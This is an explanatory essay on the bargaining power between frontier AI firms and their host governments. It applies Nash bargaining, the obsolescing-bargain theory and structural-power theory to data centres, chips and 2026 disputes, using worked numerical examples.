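# Bargaining power between frontier AI firms and their host governments

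## Firms, host governments and what gives either side leverage

A frontier AI firm is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Its host government is the government with legal authority where the firm has its headquarters, staff or main assets. The firm needs land, electricity, chips, customers and courts that enforce its contracts, and the government can grant or withhold most of these. The government, in turn, increasingly relies on the firm's models for economic growth, military work and competition with rival states.

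Frontier AI firms and their host governments both gain from cooperating, but they disagree about how much regulation the firm accepts, what subsidies it gets, which uses of its models it may refuse, and who sees a new model first. Bargaining power is a party's ability to get terms closer to what it wants. The subject became practical in 2026, when Anthropic sued the US government in a dispute over military use of its models.

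### The parties

Most of the leading firms are American. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page set of voluntary safety commitments. Basu (2026) lists the signatories in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The first five build large AI models (xAI is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX), and Nvidia designs the chips that train and run many of them. Fried names DeepSeek and Z.ai among China's leading firms in *Who Governs the Machine?*, and quotes an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that at least seven Chinese developers now produce highly capable systems.

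Very few governments have direct authority over frontier AI. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the United States and China control about 90% of the world's computing power for frontier AI, and developers in those two countries built all fifty of the highest-ranked models. Almost every other state uses the technology as a customer of cloud services. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) draws the pessimistic conclusion from this concentration that private firms decide what to build, how quickly and with what safeguards, and that state authority no longer matches where power lies. But concentration also helps the two host governments, because the critical assets are held by a handful of firms that they can easily locate.

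In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal sees little question that the Communist Party is in command in China, even though company and state interests do not always coincide. He finds no settled balance between the government and firms in the United States. Open disputes are therefore easier to observe there, and most of the recent evidence comes from American cases.

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists ways a state can help or hurt a firm. The state can give the firm priority access to chips and electricity, pay for research, shield it from antitrust cases and help it into foreign markets. It can also restrict semiconductors, cut the firm off from the grid, impose fines or block exports. Physical inputs may matter more than rules. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, puts computing power and energy ahead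 of regulation among the hurdles Anthropic faces.

The state is also a customer, though so far a small one. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites US military awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Even four awards at that ceiling would total less than 1% of the $109 billion that, by Segal's figures, the US private sector invested in AI in 2024. The US government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. A government that spends so little cannot quickly replace the firms' work, and most of the people who understand the models work for the firms.

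Politics adds to the dependence, because each side would now share the blame if the other failed. President Trump has staked his legacy on winning the AI race, and the industry has staked billions on his policies (Basu, 2026, *Trump, Big AI go all-in together*).

### Host and home governments

Research on multinational companies distinguishes between the home government, in the country where a company has its headquarters, and the host government, in a country where it invests abroad. For a Canadian mining company with a copper mine in Zambia, Canada is home and Zambia is host. Zambia controls the land, the permits and the royalties, while Canada can put diplomatic pressure on Zambia if the company complains of bad treatment. Much of the theory of bargaining between firms and states grew out of cases like this, which involve a company, a home government and a host government.

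For most frontier AI firms, one government is both home and host. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, most of their senior staff and much of their computing capacity in the United States. If the US government treats them badly, they have no stronger government to turn to for help. It can also regulate more of their business than an ordinary host could, including what they sell to foreigners, as it did in June 2026 with an export order on two Anthropic models.

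Having its home government as its host helps the firm in other respects. A government that damages its own leading AI company weakens a national champion, a domestic firm it treats as essential to the country's economy or security, whereas one that damages a foreign mining company loses a mine. A domestic firm also employs voters, and it can lobby as an insider and invoke constitutional rights against the officials who regulate it.

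The old distinction between home and host governments applies again when an American firm puts a data centre overseas. The foreign country becomes a host in the classic sense, with authority over the building and its power supply but not over the headquarters. Most European governments have even less leverage when their citizens and companies only use American models.

### Outside options and the Nash formula

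A party's outside option is what it gets if the two sides reach no agreement, and a party with a better outside option needs the deal less. A firm might move the project to another country or sell only to private customers. A government might turn to a rival supplier or use an older system.

The standard way to quantify this idea comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he asked what two fully rational people with equal bargaining skill should expect from a negotiation if each knows exactly what the other wants. He set conditions for a reasonable answer. The parties should not settle on a deal when another would make both better off. Removing options they would not have chosen should not change the result. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximizes the product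 of the two parties' gains, each measured from the no-deal point.

When the parties can settle in money, that rule becomes very simple. Each gets its outside option plus half of what remains. Write V for the total value of cooperating, F for the firm's outside option and S for the state's:

Firm's payoff = F + ½ (V − F − S)

State's payoff = S + ½ (V − F − S)

Suppose cooperation is worth 100 in total, and the firm could get 30 elsewhere and the state 20. These outside options add up to 50, leaving 50 to divide. Each side gets half of that on top of its outside option, so the firm ends with 55 and the state with 45.

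| Situation | Firm's outside option | State's outside option | Left to divide | Firm gets | State gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Firm can no longer leave | 5 | 20 | 75 | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| State finds a substitute supplier | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Both changes together | 5 | 50 | 45 | 27.5 | 72.5 |

The second row could describe a firm that has finished a data centre it cannot move. The value of cooperation is unchanged, but 12.5 points pass to the state. Economists call a demand for better terms after a partner has sunk its money "hold-up". In the third row, the state gains 15 points without doing anything to the firm. The US Department of War tried something similar in June 2026, when it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider (Fortune, 2026).

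A substitute can also become so good that no deal is worth making. If the state's outside option rose to 75 while the firm's stayed at 30, the two would total 105, more than the 100 a deal would produce, so no split could give both sides as much as they would get apart.

### When an outside option counts

The table rests on an assumption, disputed among economists, about whether an outside option that nobody would use should affect the price. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates the question with a house sale. The seller would accept £50,000 and the buyer would pay £70,000, so if they are equally patient they settle at £60,000. If a second buyer offers £59,000, the price stays the same, because the first buyer knows that the seller will not give up £60,000 to take less. If the second buyer offers £65,000, the first buyer has to match it.

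Applied to the example above, this reasoning gives the same split in the first three rows. Two equally patient parties with no income while they negotiate would divide the 100 evenly. The firm's 30 and the state's 20 are both worse than 50, so neither can credibly threaten to leave, and the firm's fall to 5 makes no difference. The state's substitute supplier, worth 50, only equals what the state already gets. It would have to be worth 60 before the state could insist on 60. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two predictions in an experiment, and the prediction that outside options do not matter unless they beat the negotiated split performed well against the conventional formula.

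*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) links the choice between the two versions to why the parties settle. If they settle because delay harms them, the outcome depends on how well each side does during the dispute, and Muthoo's reasoning about empty threats applies. If they settle because an outside event might end the talks, the outcome depends on where each side would stand afterwards, and the table is a fair guide. An election, a court ruling or a rival's better model could end a negotiation between an AI firm and a government against the wishes of both. That is a reason to use the formula here, though the direction of its results deserves more trust than their size. A worse outside option does not help the party that has it in either version.

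Being able to wait also gives either side leverage. Muthoo cites Margaret Thatcher's government, which had the Coal Board stockpile a year's worth of coal before confronting the miners' union. An AI firm can wait out a dispute with a ministry if its commercial sales are strong, and a ministry can do the same if its older software still works.

### What the formula leaves out

Nash's 1950 model assumes that neither party can affect the other's welfare without the other's consent, but governments routinely do. A government can bar a firm from contracts or restrict its sales to everyone else, which worsens the firm's outside option during the negotiation itself. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to cover such threats. Investors already have to account for them. Anthropic's 2026 share prospectus lists revenue losses, business disruption and reputational harm among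 the possible results of government action, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The company also warned that its stance on AI safety could bring political backlash or "disproportionate regulatory action", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

The assumption that both sides have full information is also unrealistic. The firm knows better than any official what its next model can do and whether it would really move a project abroad, while the government knows better how far it would go itself. When each side has reason to exaggerate, a damaging fight may be the only convincing way to show resolve. Muthoo explains many strikes and wars this way. Public promises make the problem worse. A party is harder to push if backing down would hurt it badly, but if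 both sides have publicly committed to incompatible demands, the likely result is stalemate.

Reputation matters because Washington deals repeatedly with several AI firms. Punishing one firm may be worthwhile even if the government loses more than it gains from that firm, provided the others become more compliant. Segal interprets the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic partly this way, as an apparent attempt to intimidate other technology companies. He also warns that it may lead foreign partners to distrust American suppliers.

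Firms and governments are both made up of groups that can disagree. Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, in 2018 after its employees protested. Fried noted in mid-2026 that the Department of War had shut Anthropic out of new contracts while other federal agencies kept using its models. Elections can also replace the officials a firm bargains with. Gold (2026) reports in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that in early October 2026 industry leaders were preparing for a Congress under Democratic control, despite a warm welcome at the White House.

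Law also gives the state leverage, because the state writes many of the rules under which it bargains and no private party can do the same. But courts can limit how it uses those rules. Federal courts ruled both ways on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. A legal power gives the state less leverage when a judge may soon suspend it, and it is hard for either side to know in advance how much less.

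### Structural and instrumental power

Political scientists distinguish between the instrumental and structural power of business. Instrumental power is influence that a firm gains by deliberate action, such as lobbying, donations or litigation. Structural power is influence that business has because governments need its investment, even when it does not lobby or threaten. The idea of structural power owes much to the political scientist Charles Lindblom. As Farrell and Newman (2016) summarise his argument in *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power*, firms' influence goes beyond the money they put into politics, because in a capitalist economy they decide where capital goes.

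Chile's 2014 tax reform shows both kinds of power. Business owners in the richest 1% received more than 22% of national income and paid average effective tax rates of roughly 15%. President Michelle Bachelet proposed a large tax increase to pay for education after mass student protests had put the issue on the agenda. Business warned that investment would fall and unemployment would rise, and the government conceded core parts of the bill. Fairfield (2016), in *Structural Power in Latin America*, attributes those concessions largely to structural power, which depends on policymakers believing that a reform will hurt investment. If they do not believe this, structural power is weak or irrelevant, whatever investors would actually have done. Lobbying can create that belief, so the two kinds of power reinforce each other. Fairfield's article *Structural power in comparative political economy*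 (2015) adds that either kind can shape policy alone, but that business influence is wider and more consistent when both are strong.

In the Nash formula, structural power corresponds to a low outside option for the state. Officials consider what would happen to growth, jobs or military capability without the firm, and they moderate their demands before anyone has made a threat. Firms often use instrumental power to influence officials' estimate of how the state would fare without them.

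The September accord left AI companies largely responsible for policing themselves. Officials might have written it that way because they feared slowing an investment boom, or because the companies had persuaded them in person. It can be hard to tell which from the result alone, without evidence of what the officials believed and who told them.

Voters can disrupt both. In Chile, the student movement broke what Fairfield calls an implicit business veto over tax policy, and business regained ground only when no comparable mobilisation supported the tax bill as it went through the legislature. American AI firms have little public goodwill to draw on if they face a similar movement. In a Quinnipiac poll that Basu cites, 74% of Americans said they lacked trust in AI executives.

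## How bargaining power shifts once an investment is built

A government has most reason to court investors before they have spent anything. Once a mine or data centre is built, its owner cannot easily move it, so officials can ask for more than they dared to at the start. Scholars of international business call this erosion of the investor's terms the obsolescing bargain. The classic cases come from copper and oil, and the evidence from other industries is mixed. How far it applies to frontier AI depends on how long a firm's assets stay valuable and whether anyone else could run them.

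### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon set out the idea in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). His typical case was a foreign company extracting raw materials in a developing country. The company starts in the stronger position because it has capital, technology and skilled managers that the country lacks, and it could take them elsewhere. The government therefore offers generous terms to win the project.

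Once the company builds, its money becomes a sunk investment, meaning money spent on an asset that would lose much of its value if the owner moved it or sold it for another use. According to Eden, Lenway and Schuler's *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, Vernon expected that the government would gradually come to feel it was getting too little, especially if the project was far more profitable than predicted and the company sent large sums home. Meanwhile, local people would learn the business and some would start competing firms, so the country could replace at least part of what the foreign company brought. When officials decided that the country was giving up more than it gained from the company, they would reopen the deal and might raise the company's taxes or take the whole project.

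Building lowers the company's outside option, and local learning raises the state's. Together, these changes halved the firm's payoff in the Nash example. *Integrating host-country political heterogeneity into MNE–state bargaining* (Bhaumik, Estrin and Narula, 2024) treats the obsolescing bargain as a form of hold-up, using the example of the attempt to renegotiate the contract for Enron's Dabhol power station in India.

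*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990) cites a count of at least 1,535 firms that foreign owners had to give up in 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976. But those firms made up only 4.4% of the book value of foreign-owned business in those countries.

Some companies also defended themselves better than others. The American companies Kennecott and Anaconda had both invested in copper mines in Chile, which nationalised the mines in 1971. By then, Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad, and it recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda had built no alliances in Chile and got nothing, according to a study by Theodore Moran that Eden and colleagues summarise.

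### Tests in manufacturing

Factories are a better guide to AI than mines, because a manufacturer's advantage lies partly in technology that keeps changing. In *Bargaining Power of Multinationals and Host Governments*, Fagre and Wells (1982) measured bargaining success by how much of a subsidiary the foreign parent owned. Many governments wanted subsidiaries to have local shareholders, but many parents preferred full ownership. Because some parents did not mind sharing ownership, Fagre and Wells adjusted for each parent's usual practice. From its stake in the subsidiary being studied, they subtracted its average stake in its subsidiaries in Europe, where rules rarely limited ownership. They made a similar adjustment for each country.

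Ownership appeared to depend on the company's level of technology, how distinctive and varied its products were, how much the subsidiary exported to other parts of the company, and competition from other multinationals. The size of the investment did not seem to matter significantly. This gives AI firms reason to doubt that heavy spending alone will earn them better treatment, although the comparison is imperfect because many large projects were in countries with lenient ownership rules anyway.

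Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, ran a larger test on 563 subsidiaries of US manufacturers in 49 developing countries. He surveyed large American firms by post, choosing those that made at least a fifth of their sales abroad and excluding those in oil and mining. He also used ownership as his measure and acknowledged its defects. The same 60% stake, for example, can reflect different bargaining results. If the parent wanted 100% and the government wanted to hold it to 50%, the parent has won only 10 of the 50 points in dispute. If the parent wanted 66% and the government wanted 40%, it has won 20 of 26.

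His results supported the idea that relative bargaining power shapes the terms, but he did not find the built-in erosion seen in mining and oil. Governments could gain bargaining power where technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied into a worldwide production network. Where technology kept changing and production was becoming more integrated across borders, the company's position eroded very slowly and could even improve.

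Bargaining power shifts over time, so comparing subsidiaries across countries is an indirect way to study it. Vachani (1995), in *Enhancing the Obsolescing Bargain Theory*, followed US and European manufacturers in India for fifteen years after restrictive legislation and found that their bargaining position did erode. American companies kept a smaller share of their original ownership than British and other European ones. Vachani's main refinement was to distinguish the stake a company holds at one moment from the proportion it keeps over the years, because different factors explain each. Eden and colleagues report that technology-intensive companies and larger investments resisted this erosion better in the long run, so size may help a firm keep good terms even if it does little to help the firm obtain them.

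In Mexico, bargaining power shifted toward the foreign investors instead. Douglas Bennett and Kenneth Sharpe found in 1979 that the Mexican government was strongest when foreign carmakers wanted to enter its market. After they entered, local suppliers and customers came to depend on them and, by Thomas and Worrall's account, became a powerful lobby for them. The Indian and Mexican results are compatible if the firm and the government both become more dependent on each other after entry. Which side gains would then depend on how quickly each could replace the other.

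### Oil prices and nationalisation

Oil gives the clearest evidence on timing. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) covers the industry worldwide from 1960 to 2006 and finds that governments were more likely to nationalise when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The researchers' VoxEU summary of an earlier version, which covered 73 nationalisations up to 2002, reports that most took place in the 1970s, when oil was expensive. Nationalisations almost disappeared in the 1980s and 1990s and returned when prices recovered. In December 2006 Shell sold control of the Sakhalin-2 field to Russia's Gazprom after a state environmental agency threatened its licence. In June 2007 ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips had to abandon multibillion-dollar projects in Venezuela.

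The link with weak institutions also held when the researchers compared each country with itself over time, so it does not arise only because some countries are always prone to seizing oil fields. The price effect is harder to isolate because high prices reached every producer at once in the 1970s, and governments may have been copying one another's seizures, an explanation Kobrin explored in 1985.

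Multinationals tend to run oil fields more efficiently than governments do, and a tax that rose with the oil price would give the state its share of a boom while leaving companies a reason to keep drilling. Governments sometimes seize the fields anyway. Guriev and colleagues attribute this to the government being both a party to the tax agreement and its enforcer, so nobody outside can hold it to the agreed rate. If the field is valuable enough today compared with what the company would pay in future, the government takes it, even though output will suffer.

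States with stronger institutions reopen deals too, usually by milder means. Britain changed its basic North Sea tax rate several times, raising it from 45% in 1978 to 75% in 1982, as Thomas and Worrall note.

### When restraint pays

A government that forces worse terms on one investor may deter others. Whether that risk restrains the government depends on how much it would gain immediately and how much it cares about the future.

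Suppose a firm spends $10 billion on an AI data centre whose future earnings are worth just enough to cover the cost. If it left, it could recover $3 billion by selling or moving assets. Before construction, the firm would refuse any deal worth less than $10 billion, but afterwards it would stay for anything above $3 billion, so the other $7 billion is exposed to hold-up. If the state would get nothing from the site without the firm, the Nash formula splits the $7 billion evenly and the firm loses $3.5 billion. A firm that foresees this will not build unless the state compensates it in advance or makes a promise the firm can believe.

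Now suppose that restraint brings the state new investment worth $1 billion a year to it in taxes, jobs and services, for as long as it keeps its word. The present value of that stream is $1 billion divided by the state's discount rate, the rate at which it marks down future benefits for each year of waiting:

- At 10%, the stream is worth $10 billion. That is more than the $7 billion at stake, so restraint pays.
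- At 20%, it is worth only $5 billion, and the state gains more by taking the $7 billion.

The break-even rate is about 14%. A minister who expects to lose office next year may act as though the rate were far higher. Courts and legislatures that hold governments to long-term commitments have the opposite effect, which fits the finding that oil companies were safer where political institutions were stronger.

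The oil-price result also has a counterpart here. If a boom raised the value of the site to $14 billion and changed nothing else, $11 billion would be exposed, and restraint would no longer be worthwhile even at 10%. Officials who expected the boom to last would also expect more from future investors, so the temptation to demand new terms is greatest when high profits look temporary. An AI firm should probably expect such demands when its data centres are most profitable, which is also when it will find it hardest to argue that it can't afford them.

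New investment will not depend only on whether a government keeps its word. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group arm that finances private business, lists a predictable regulatory environment among the things that attract data centres, along with electricity, fibre links, land and finance (IFC, 2026). A country with plenty of spare electricity might therefore lose less than $1 billion a year by breaking its word.

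Thomas and Worrall worked out what kind of agreement can survive when no court can enforce it. In a single period, or a known final one, the state would take everything, and a company that knew this would never invest. If the relationship continues indefinitely, an agreement can hold as long as keeping it is always worth more to the state than breaking it. In their model, the best such agreement starts with too little investment, which grows over time, and delays payments to the state. As those payments get closer, the state has more to lose by cheating, so the company can safely invest more.

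Under such an agreement, the company's expected future returns fall over time without anyone breaking a promise, so a rising tax bill does not by itself prove that a state has acted in bad faith. A tax holiday follows the same logic by giving the company its best years first. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data-centre operators. It will be credible if investors believe that India expects to want new data centres throughout those years.

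### Revisions to the model

By about 2000 many scholars thought the model was no longer useful, because governments were competing to attract multinationals and rarely fought them. Ramamurti (2001), in *The Obsolescing ‘Bargaining Model’?*, argued that bargaining had moved to two levels. Home and host governments first negotiate general rules on foreign investment, directly or through international institutions. Individual companies then bargain with host governments within those rules.

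A treaty that stops the host from changing agreed terms can solve the hold-up problem. But Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015) argue in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries* that when a few poor countries sign such treaties, this can push all the others into signing and leave them all worse off. They also point out that a company facing hold-up has a reason to influence the host country's politics by any means available.

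Eden and colleagues kept Vernon's focus on each side's goals, resources and constraints, but dropped the assumption that bargaining centres on entry and then turns against the company. In their political bargaining model, companies and governments negotiate repeatedly over policies that affect a whole industry. Their goals differ but need not conflict, and rival companies, campaign groups, earlier contracts and international agreements limit what either side can do. The model treats the obsolescing bargain as a rare special case. It suits AI better than Vernon's version because firms and officials negotiate constantly over export rules, testing, electricity and military use, and no single entry agreement settles those questions. However, it is also harder to prove wrong. Vernon predicted which side would gain over time, but the claim that the stronger party wins yields no prediction until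 someone has measured strength independently of the result.

### Which AI assets a state can hold hostage

The World Bank's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends Vernon's argument to data centres and chip factories, which require large investments tied to one place. Once these are built, a government can withdraw preferential tax rates, renegotiate access to land or power, require companies to keep data in the country or, in extreme cases, expropriate the assets. Firms worry more about sudden changes to the rules than about ordinary regulation, and those that fear such moves may commit for shorter periods and transfer fewer capabilities.

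Some parts of a data centre are more exposed to government pressure than others, though. The building, the cooling system and the grid connection are the closest thing in AI to a mine, because they cannot be moved, they last a long time, and another company could use them. Where electricity is scarce, the grid connection may be the most valuable part of the site. It is also the easiest part for a government to interfere with, because the government can change the price or terms of supply without touching the firm's property.

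Chips are portable and other buyers want them, so they would account for much of the $3 billion that the firm in the example could recover. Unlike an oil well, they have a resale price that rises with the value of the site during a boom. But the firm has to be able to remove them, and a government that blocked their removal could put the whole $10 billion at risk. Chips also lose value quickly when better ones appear, whoever owns them.

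Training a model can cost a firm a great deal of money that it will never get back, but the resulting weights, the numbers that make up the model, are stored in a file that the firm can copy to another country. A government that captured an intact copy could run the model on its own computers. The firm would still have the original but would lose secrecy and perhaps customers. The captured copy would fall behind as the firm trained new models, unless the government could improve it.

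That would take know-how of the kind Eden and colleagues call tacit resources, which are hard to copy because people acquire them by practice. In Vernon's account, local people eventually learn the foreign company's business, which makes the company replaceable. Officials and local engineers can learn to operate today's model, but the frontier firm may have moved on to a newer one by the time they do. Kobrin's finding about changing technology applies most directly here. If progress slowed for several years, the state would have time to catch up, and the bargain would start to erode as Vernon predicted.

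### Why replacing chips renews the firm's leverage

A copper mine can produce for decades after the foreign company has finished building it. A frontier data centre needs new chips every few years to stay competitive, so the firm regularly has further investment still to make.

Suppose that $4 billion of the earlier $10 billion site went on the building and power supply, which keep their value, and $6 billion on chips, which lose a fifth of their original value each year. A firm that buys all its chips at once puts the full $10 billion within the state's reach on the first day. It could instead fill the site gradually, buying $1.2 billion of chips a year and replacing each batch after five years.

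| Start of year | Value on site if the firm buys all its chips at once | Value on site if it buys a fifth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 2 | $8.8 billion | $6.2 billion |
| 3 | $7.6 billion | $6.9 billion |
| 4 | $6.4 billion | $7.4 billion |
| 5 | $5.2 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 6, after the firm buys new chips | $10.0 billion | $7.6 billion |

If the firm makes its purchases gradually, the state can never seize more than $7.6 billion in assets, and the firm can always withhold the next $1.2 billion. If the state seized the site and bought no chips of its own, only the building and power supply would still have value five years later.

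Thomas and Worrall cite evidence from Moran that chemical companies also split their investments into stages, although this was less efficient, so that they would have something new to offer when governments pressed them. In Canada, Imperial Oil cancelled its Cold Lake tar sands project in 1981, after oil prices fell and the government introduced a new energy policy, and later resumed it in six stages. Staging is expensive for an AI firm too, because a half-empty data hall earns little while competitors fill theirs.

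Replacing chips also protects the firm less than the table might suggest. When the firm buys $6 billion of new chips, it can put them in its existing hall or spend another $4 billion on a building and power supply elsewhere. If the old hall has no resale value, the firm will stay unless the state demands more than $4 billion. The firm's grid connection therefore still ties it to the site after its old chips no longer do, and a long wait for power elsewhere would let the state demand even more.

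The firm also needs to control the next purchase of chips. If the host government can buy equivalent chips itself, or bring in a rival that will, it loses little when the original firm refuses. A government outside the United States and China may find this difficult, but the US government could much more easily find another American company to take over the hall.

### Does the model fit a domestic firm?

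The hold-up problem does not depend on a firm's nationality, so it applies to leading AI firms even though most of them are domestic and Vernon described a company with a foreign parent. A domestic firm cannot move a substation any more easily than a foreign firm can, and British oil companies paid the higher North Sea taxes just as foreign ones did.

A domestic firm is in some ways more exposed than a foreign one. Chile could take Kennecott's mine but not its American headquarters, whereas a domestic firm's headquarters is also within its government's reach. The investment treaties that come from Ramamurti's first level of bargaining don't help it either, because they protect foreign investors. It has to rely on domestic law, including constitutional limits on taking property without compensation.

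Politics usually favours the domestic firm, and domestic ownership removes one grievance in Vernon's account, that profits go to a parent company abroad. But a firm's standing in the country may matter more than its nationality. Eden and Molot (2002), in *Insiders, outsiders and host country bargains*, show how Ford, General Motors and Chrysler became insiders in Canada over decades, a status that the Auto Pact of 1965 formalised. When Honda, Toyota and Hyundai built Canadian plants in the 1980s, the American companies bargained as the established industry. A government could likewise treat two AI firms of the same nationality very differently if one had more political allies.

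A domestic government can also be the side that gets locked in, a situation closer to the case of the Mexican carmakers than to that of Chilean copper. The World Bank finds that switching costs are high throughout the AI industry, which makes a firm's withdrawal a credible possibility even if it never threatens to leave. A ministry that has rebuilt its work around one firm's model has sunk its own money and effort into it, and the firm can ask for better terms at renewal.

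Vernon's model therefore fits a domestic AI firm's buildings and power supply reasonably well, and the rest of its business less well. A government seems much less likely to seize a site than to change the terms gradually, such as by raising the electricity price or demanding priority use of the chips. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 is weak evidence either way, because it did not follow from the completion of a data centre. A better test would be a case in which a government promised a firm cheap power to get a large site built, then raised the price soon after the site opened.

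## Governments' dependence on private investment

A government may have power over a data centre that a firm has already built but still need the firm to build more. Political scientists have debated since the 1970s how far this need for future investment lets businesses shape policy without asking for anything. With AI, this influence depends on how much of a country's growth, share prices and tax revenue relies on spending by a few companies, and on whether officials avoid acting against those companies as a result.

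### How investment constrains officials

A government can order people to pay tax, but it has to induce them to build factories or hire workers. Charles Lindblom built his 1982 article "The Market as Prison" on this point, and Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates it with the minimum wage. Many voters might like the idea of doubling the minimum wage overnight, but unemployment would rise and capital would leave the country. Parties expect this, so they don't promise the increase. Lindblom compared the market to a prison because the punishment is automatic, and employers who lay off staff may not be thinking about politics.

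In a 1977 essay that Jacobin republished as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, the sociologist Fred Block gave two reasons why officials of any ideology care about investment. A state's ability to tax and borrow depends on economic activity, and voters turn against governments that preside over a slump. Block also argued that firms can put pressure on governments without a common plan, because each firm judges for itself whether the country is a good place to invest. He called the sum of these judgements business confidence. The judgements are short-sighted because each firm considers only its own profits, so confidence could fall in response to an AI safety rule even if the rule would help the whole industry by preventing a serious accident.

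Suppose Congress considers requiring a licence to train very large models. Cloud companies expect lower profits and postpone some data centres, construction workers lose jobs, and tax receipts fall. If officials foresee this, they may weaken the bill without any lobbying. Nothing visible happens in that case, which makes the theory hard to test.

Politicians clearly want credit for growth. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that President Trump promoted strong growth figures on the way to a rally after the government published them on 29 October 2026, days before the midterm elections. This fits Block's second reason, though it does not prove that fear of losing the growth changed any particular policy.

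### Taxes that need not reduce investment

In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to examine whether governments have to protect the income of capital owners. They concluded that, once suitable taxes and transfers are in place, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment.

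A profits tax can leave a firm's rate of return on new investment unchanged if the firm can deduct the investment immediately. Suppose a firm can spend $100 million on a project that will bring in $120 million a year later. A 50% tax takes half of the $120 million, but the firm also deducts the $100 million from its other taxable profits, which saves it $50 million at once. In effect, the government pays half of the cost and receives half of the proceeds. The firm puts in $50 million of its own money and gets back $60 million, the same 20% return it would earn without the tax.

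| | Firm's own outlay | Firm's proceeds a year later | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $100 million | $120 million | 20% |
| 50% tax with immediate deduction | $50 million | $60 million | 20% |
| Firm invests just before the tax starts | $100 million | $60 million | −40% |

The last row shows where governments do depend on capital. A firm that invests before the tax begins gets no deduction but still pays half of the proceeds in tax, so it waits. Przeworski and Wallerstein found that policies that don't reduce investment once in force can still reduce it while firms are expecting them. The government could prevent this delay by allowing the deduction from the day it announces the tax. It could also impose the tax without warning, but a surprise tax on finished sites is a form of hold-up and might deter investors for years.

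A heavy tax on AI profits therefore need not slow the building of data centres, though a long public debate over whether to introduce one might. The example also assumes that the firm has no better place to build. A firm that could build only once, but could choose the country, would compare a profit of $20 million without the tax to $10 million with it. Regulation usually includes no deduction for investment costs, so a rule that stops a firm from selling its best model lowers the return on its data centre without refunding any of what it spent.

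### Why the constraint varies

Capitalist countries differ enormously in what they tax and regulate, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that treats the market as a prison. *Business Power and Social Policy* (Hacker and Pierson, 2002) accepts that the threat of lost investment constrains governments but argues that the strength of this constraint varies. It depends partly on whether officials find the threat credible, and threats from firms whose assets are hard to move are less so. It also depends on the policy. A duty to report safety incidents costs an AI company very little compared with a data centre, so officials have little reason to fear that it will reduce investment. Even when investment falls seriously, a government learns only that something is wrong, not what to do about it, and a policy that hurts some companies may help others.

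Federalism matters because firms can move between the states of one country more easily than between countries. Before the Great Depression, American state governments were reluctant to adopt social programmes that might drive employers to neighbouring states. In the 1930s, policymaking shifted to the federal government, and employers lost much of this advantage. They had to rely on lobbying in a hostile political climate, and Congress passed the Social Security Act in 1935.

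The Depression shifted policymaking toward the federal government, but it may also have weakened the threat of lower investment. Block argues that this threat loses its force in a deep slump, because investment has already collapsed and the public wants action. The New Deal fits both explanations, so one cannot tell from it how much federalism contributed by itself.

OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from state AI laws, although the federalism argument suggests that American AI companies should want states to make the rules because they are strongest against individual states. The likely reason is that many of these laws apply to any company that offers its model in the state, wherever it builds. A company that moves a data centre from California to Nevada must still follow California's rules on products sold to Californians. State governments probably have more power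 over how AI companies sell than over where they build.

Hacker and Pierson also warn against inferring influence from who supported a policy in the end. A company may endorse a bill because it is the least bad one likely to pass. The same caution applies to the six signatures on the White House accord.

### The bank rescues of 2008

In the autumn of 2008, Britain and the United States both wanted to put public money into their large banks. The political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke compared the results. The US Treasury called in the heads of nine large banks and pressed all of them to accept public capital, including healthy banks that did not want it. In Britain, HSBC refused to take part, which defeated the government's plan to recapitalise the whole industry. The British state ended up with large stakes in the weakest banks, Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds.

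In *The economic footprint of its banks helped the US*, Culpepper attributes the difference to where the banks expected to earn their money. Both governments feared a banking collapse, but no healthy large bank in the American market could credibly defy regulators there, because its future depended on that market. HSBC, by contrast, earned most of its revenue outside Britain. Because the American government had this leverage, its taxpayers shared some of the gains when the stronger banks recovered.

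Woll (2016) also studied the bank rescues and found that differences in lobbying could not explain why the rescues varied between countries. Banks did best when they took no collective action, because the government then had to carry the burden of stabilising the economy. This can be reconciled with Culpepper's explanation, because HSBC did not need to organise the other banks. It could spoil a plan that required every bank to take part simply by staying out.

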